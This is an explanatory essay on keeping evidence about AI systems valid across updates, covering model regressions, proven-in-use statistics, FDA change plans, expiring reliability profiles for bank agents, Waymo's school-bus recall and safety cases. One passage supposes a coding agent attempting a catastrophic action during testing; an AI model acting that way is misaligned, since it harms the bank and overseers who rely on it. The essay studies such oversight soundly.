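Suppose the hospital has installed its dose checker, version 3.2, behind a fixed dosing table. Six weeks later, the supplier releases version 3.3, which makes fewer mistakes on average, but all the hospital's evidence comes from version 3.2.

### One version in one setting

A new version of an AI system can make fewer mistakes overall but more on an important type of task. Suppose, again using invented figures for the hospital, that version 3.2 gave the wrong verdict on 100 of 10,000 graded orders and version 3.3 gets 60 wrong. The new version may have corrected 80 of the old mistakes and made 40 new ones. If all 40 are among 200 orders for children's liquid antibiotics, which the old version handled perfectly, the failure rate for that task type has risen from zero to 20%. Engineers call such a new failure a *regression*.

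*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under the same name. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions. Critics replied that GPT-4's usual answer had changed, not its ability, because the March version tended to call numbers prime and the June version tended to call them composite. That is a fair point about capability, but a user who relied on the answers would have received more wrong ones either way. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

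An update can also weaken a safeguard that depends on the model. The newer of the two Gemini Flash models that Rabanser and colleagues tested was more accurate, but its confidence ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A hospital that sent low-confidence orders to a pharmacist would have lost much of that safeguard by switching to the newer model. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that updating to a more accurate model can also make a person and model perform worse together if the new model errs where the person had learned to trust the old one.

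Rerunning old tests on a new version takes little work, because the hospital already knows the correct answers. But the supplier must not use the same orders to choose between versions. A version whose failure probability is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the supplier tries 20 such versions and they fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The hospital therefore needs some orders that the supplier has never seen.

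The evidence can also become invalid when the model stays the same. A new neonatal unit changes the mix of cases, and a new ordering form may change how doctors write doses. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. The agency assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings.

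### What "proven in use" requires

Standards for conventional systems let manufacturers count past service as evidence. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, a component can qualify as *proven in use* if it has a clearly limited function and its records show that dangerous design faults are unlikely. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident for its most critical class. That record gives 70% confidence that the rate is below one incident per billion hours. Reaching 95% confidence would take three billion hours without an incident.

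A large number of hours is not enough by itself. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. The client wants to use it where the standard permits fewer than one failure in ten million hours. By the rule of three, 30 million hours would be enough for 95% confidence, but only if the record meets several conditions:

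| Condition for using the record | How an updated or relocated model can break it |
|---|---|
| Future inputs have the same distribution as past ones | The hospital adds a ward, a drug or a new ordering form |
| The likelihood of failure stays constant | The supplier retrains the model or edits its prompt |
| Someone detected every failure | Nobody reviews the orders that the checker accepted |
| The output depends only on the current input | The model uses randomness or remembers earlier conversations |
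| No hidden factor affects the result | A connected tool or server changes without notice |

Even careful developers can miss hidden factors that affect their software. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to keep a program from depending on satellite navigation and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

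They also insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical, not just similar. Their example is a program with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs can trigger. If the old records contain no such input and the new application sometimes produces it, the program will fail despite its failure-free record. The requirement makes sense for strict targets. If one input in 1,000 is of a new kind, the failure probability can rise by up to one in 1,000. That hardly matters if the limit is one in ten, but it is 100 times a limit of one in 100,000.

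Frequent releases make it hard to build up a record for each version. With 1,000 orders a day and a new version each month, the hospital collects only about 30,000 orders per version. Even if every one is correct, they support an upper limit of only one error in 10,000 orders. Hospitals could pool their records, but only if they used the same version in similar conditions.

Some of the evidence for an old version can carry over to a new one if there is separate evidence about the change. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that version 3.2 met the limit and 90% sure that version 3.3 is no worse. The chance that either judgment is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that version 3.3 meets the limit. The assessor needs evidence for the 90%, such as a comparison of both versions on each task type, and a better average is not enough.

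### Changes agreed in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs FDA clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A developer who retrains a model every few months would therefore face repeated reviews or have to stop updating the product. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, and the FDA issued final guidance on it for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer describes future changes in its first application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again.

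The plan has three parts. The first describes each planned change, such as retraining on orders from new hospitals. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and how the changes might interact.

The device must stay within its intended use. A plan for the dose checker might allow quarterly retraining on adult orders, with the inputs and the accept-or-flag output unchanged, but it could not allow an adult checker to be adapted for newborns. If a retrained version missed any of the pass marks, the supplier could not release it under the plan.

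The strength of the protection depends on those pass marks. The supplier needs about 18,500 separate orders of one task type for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate on that type has doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing both versions on the same orders can reduce this number. A regression in a task type that the plan does not list could still go unnoticed.

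Small declines can also add up. If each monthly update is allowed a failure rate 10% higher than the last, the rate can triple in a year. The supplier should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA originally authorised. Similarly, under US law, a competitor claiming that its new device is equivalent to an existing one (the predicate) must compare it with the predicate as it was before any changes under the predicate's plan.

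In aviation, manufacturers need approval for changes to a certified design and must report dangerous failures in service. Regulators can then order repairs or ground the aircraft. For learned systems, EASA's concept paper adds a *continuous safety assessment*. The manufacturer decides what data to record in flight, sets targets and alarm thresholds, and regularly checks that the design assumptions still hold. For a traffic detector, the manufacturer might compare the rate of missed aircraft with the assumed rate and check whether the mix of weather in flight matches the training data.

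Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it in time. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA had already issued instructions to pilots and allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

### Reliability profiles that lapse

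In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft dated September 2026, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that approval of AI agents in banks expire by default. Each agent would have a profile that states what it may do and what evidence supports it. Several of the group work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. In April 2026, US banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk, so banks have no common test for such agents.

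A profile applies to one deployment, including its model version, tools and access rights. It states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. It also sets *floors*, which are minimum results the agent must meet regardless of its average. Evidence can come from the bank's own documents, the bank's tests or an independent assessor's tests. If the evidence is stronger for some of the four parts than for others, the headline rating is the rating of the part with the weakest evidence.

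Every profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it. In Hsu and colleagues' example of a coding agent, the profile lasts for one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. In another example, a bank uses an agent to handle payment problems. When the vendor releases a new model for the agent, the bank suspends the profile until it has repeated the tests, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day.

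A change in people's behaviour can matter as much as a new model. If an agent is supposed to act only with human approval, Hsu and colleagues want the bank to examine how long staff spend on each proposal, how often they edit or reject one, and whether they catch planted mistakes. If staff approve everything by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

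Making approval lapse is a sensible default, because anyone who wants to keep using a changed system must then show that it is still safe. But an expiry date does not make the evidence strong. One floor for the coding agent is that it must not attempt a catastrophic action during the test, but meeting that floor in 300 independent scenarios only supports an upper limit of one in 100 on the rate of such attempts. The dose checker's hospital would need 10,000 orders a day, ten times as many as it has, to repeat a test of 300,000 fresh orders every month.

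Hsu and colleagues do not settle which changes require a full retest and which need only a partial one. They also accept that a profile describes a single moment and that some risk remains between tests. Their proposal still needs trials in real banks to show whether its measures predict incidents.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the fullest public record of a learned system at work without a person at the controls. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much driving it would take to show that such cars are safe. Americans then suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse takes:

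3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven distances on that scale. Its cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding two million a week, according to US regulators cited in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). But the cars used many software versions over those miles. At two million miles a week, a version used by the whole fleet for 11 weeks would cover 22 million miles, less than a tenth of RAND's figure.

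Less severe crashes are common enough to compare with human drivers' crashes sooner. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025) that covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crash data from reports that companies must file with the federal government. For the human baseline, they used crash records for similar vehicles, roads and places, adjusted for injuries that people never report to the police.

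Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections than the human baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Crashes with suspected serious injuries were 85% less frequent, although that estimate is based on very few events. Waymo's cars were not significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types.

This is strong evidence that the cars injured fewer people than average human drivers would have on those streets. However, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles at RAND's rate, so the study is too small to compare deaths. The baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a careful, sober driver. The study doesn't cover traffic violations that don't end in a crash.

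### Stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a rule that any new driver learns. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened the investigation recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles.

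In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed the component that supplies its inputs, which predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, so the car drove on.

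The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions, so the fault did not increase its crash rate.

The problem continued after the repair. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded the 20th violation of the school year by 1 December. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. Waymo told Reuters that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March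 2026.

At least one of the later violations involved a different weakness. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are a low standard for comparison here too. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter, which the recall report does not include.

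When CBS News asked about the investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record. That record is useful to a city deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries, but it provides little evidence about whether a child can safely step off a bus in front of a robotaxi, because such encounters make up a tiny part of the miles driven.

Tighter operating limits can protect people while engineers look for a cause. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving in the district while students were getting on and off buses, but a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company refused. When Waymo later found, in 2026, that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways at speed, it did restrict freeway driving until it had a remedy, according to a recall notice from NHTSA. Waymo reported to NHTSA that it began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway service from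 25 June.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines tests, process evidence, guards and service data in one argument. Its writers start with the main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. In *Assurance 2.0*, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop, they also record *defeaters*, specific reasons a claim might be false. They must refute each defeater with evidence, change the system, or openly accept the remaining risk.

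The hospital might claim that fewer than one in 100,000 orders leads to a missed lethal overdose. It relies on the dosing table for the drugs listed there and on the learned checker for the rest:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Chance that the step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installed checker is the one tested | Digital fingerprint of the model and prompt | The supplier may have changed a setting | 1% |
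| The dosing table blocks excessive doses of listed drugs | Code review and tests on both sides of each limit | Some limits may be out of date | 1% |
| The checker meets the limit for other drugs | 300,000 test orders with no observed failure | The result may be luck | 5% |
| The graders noticed the failures | They caught all 300 planted failures | Real failures may look different | 2% |
| The test covered every task type now in use | Monthly comparison with current orders | An unlisted type may have appeared | Unknown |

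The first four doubts add up to 9%. Whether or not they are linked, the hospital can be at least 91% confident in its claim, provided the fifth step holds. It has no figure for that step, so it cannot give an unconditional confidence level. Another million test orders from the same source would shrink the 5% but would not supply the missing figure. The hospital could look for new task types, restrict the checker to cases it has tested, or state the condition in its claim.

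Even the 9% is uncertain, because the separate figures behind it are partly judgments. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found examples where the methods gave implausible results. Adding up the doubts is useful mainly for showing which step most needs work.

Mistakes often occur before anyone measures reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, as with the 737 MAX, or to earlier steps such as the search for hazards. Similarly, a flawless test of the dose checker would not protect a patient from a dangerous delay if the hospital had not identified such delays as a hazard.

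The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage *confirmation bias*. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The loss of a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, supports her argument. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case, completed shortly before the fire, was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

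Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them, and that recorded defeaters and independent critics can correct it. A hospital could pay a second team to argue that the checker is unsafe and publish both arguments. This seems better than a case with no opponent, but there is little experimental evidence on how well it works. Its effectiveness also depends on who pays the critics and whether the critics can delay the release.

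A well-organised case makes updates easier. When version 3.3 arrives, the hospital can keep its evidence for the dosing table if the table and its software have not changed. It has to confirm the new version's fingerprint and repeat the tests of the checker. If the new version makes different kinds of mistakes, the hospital must also plant mistakes of those kinds to see whether the graders notice them.
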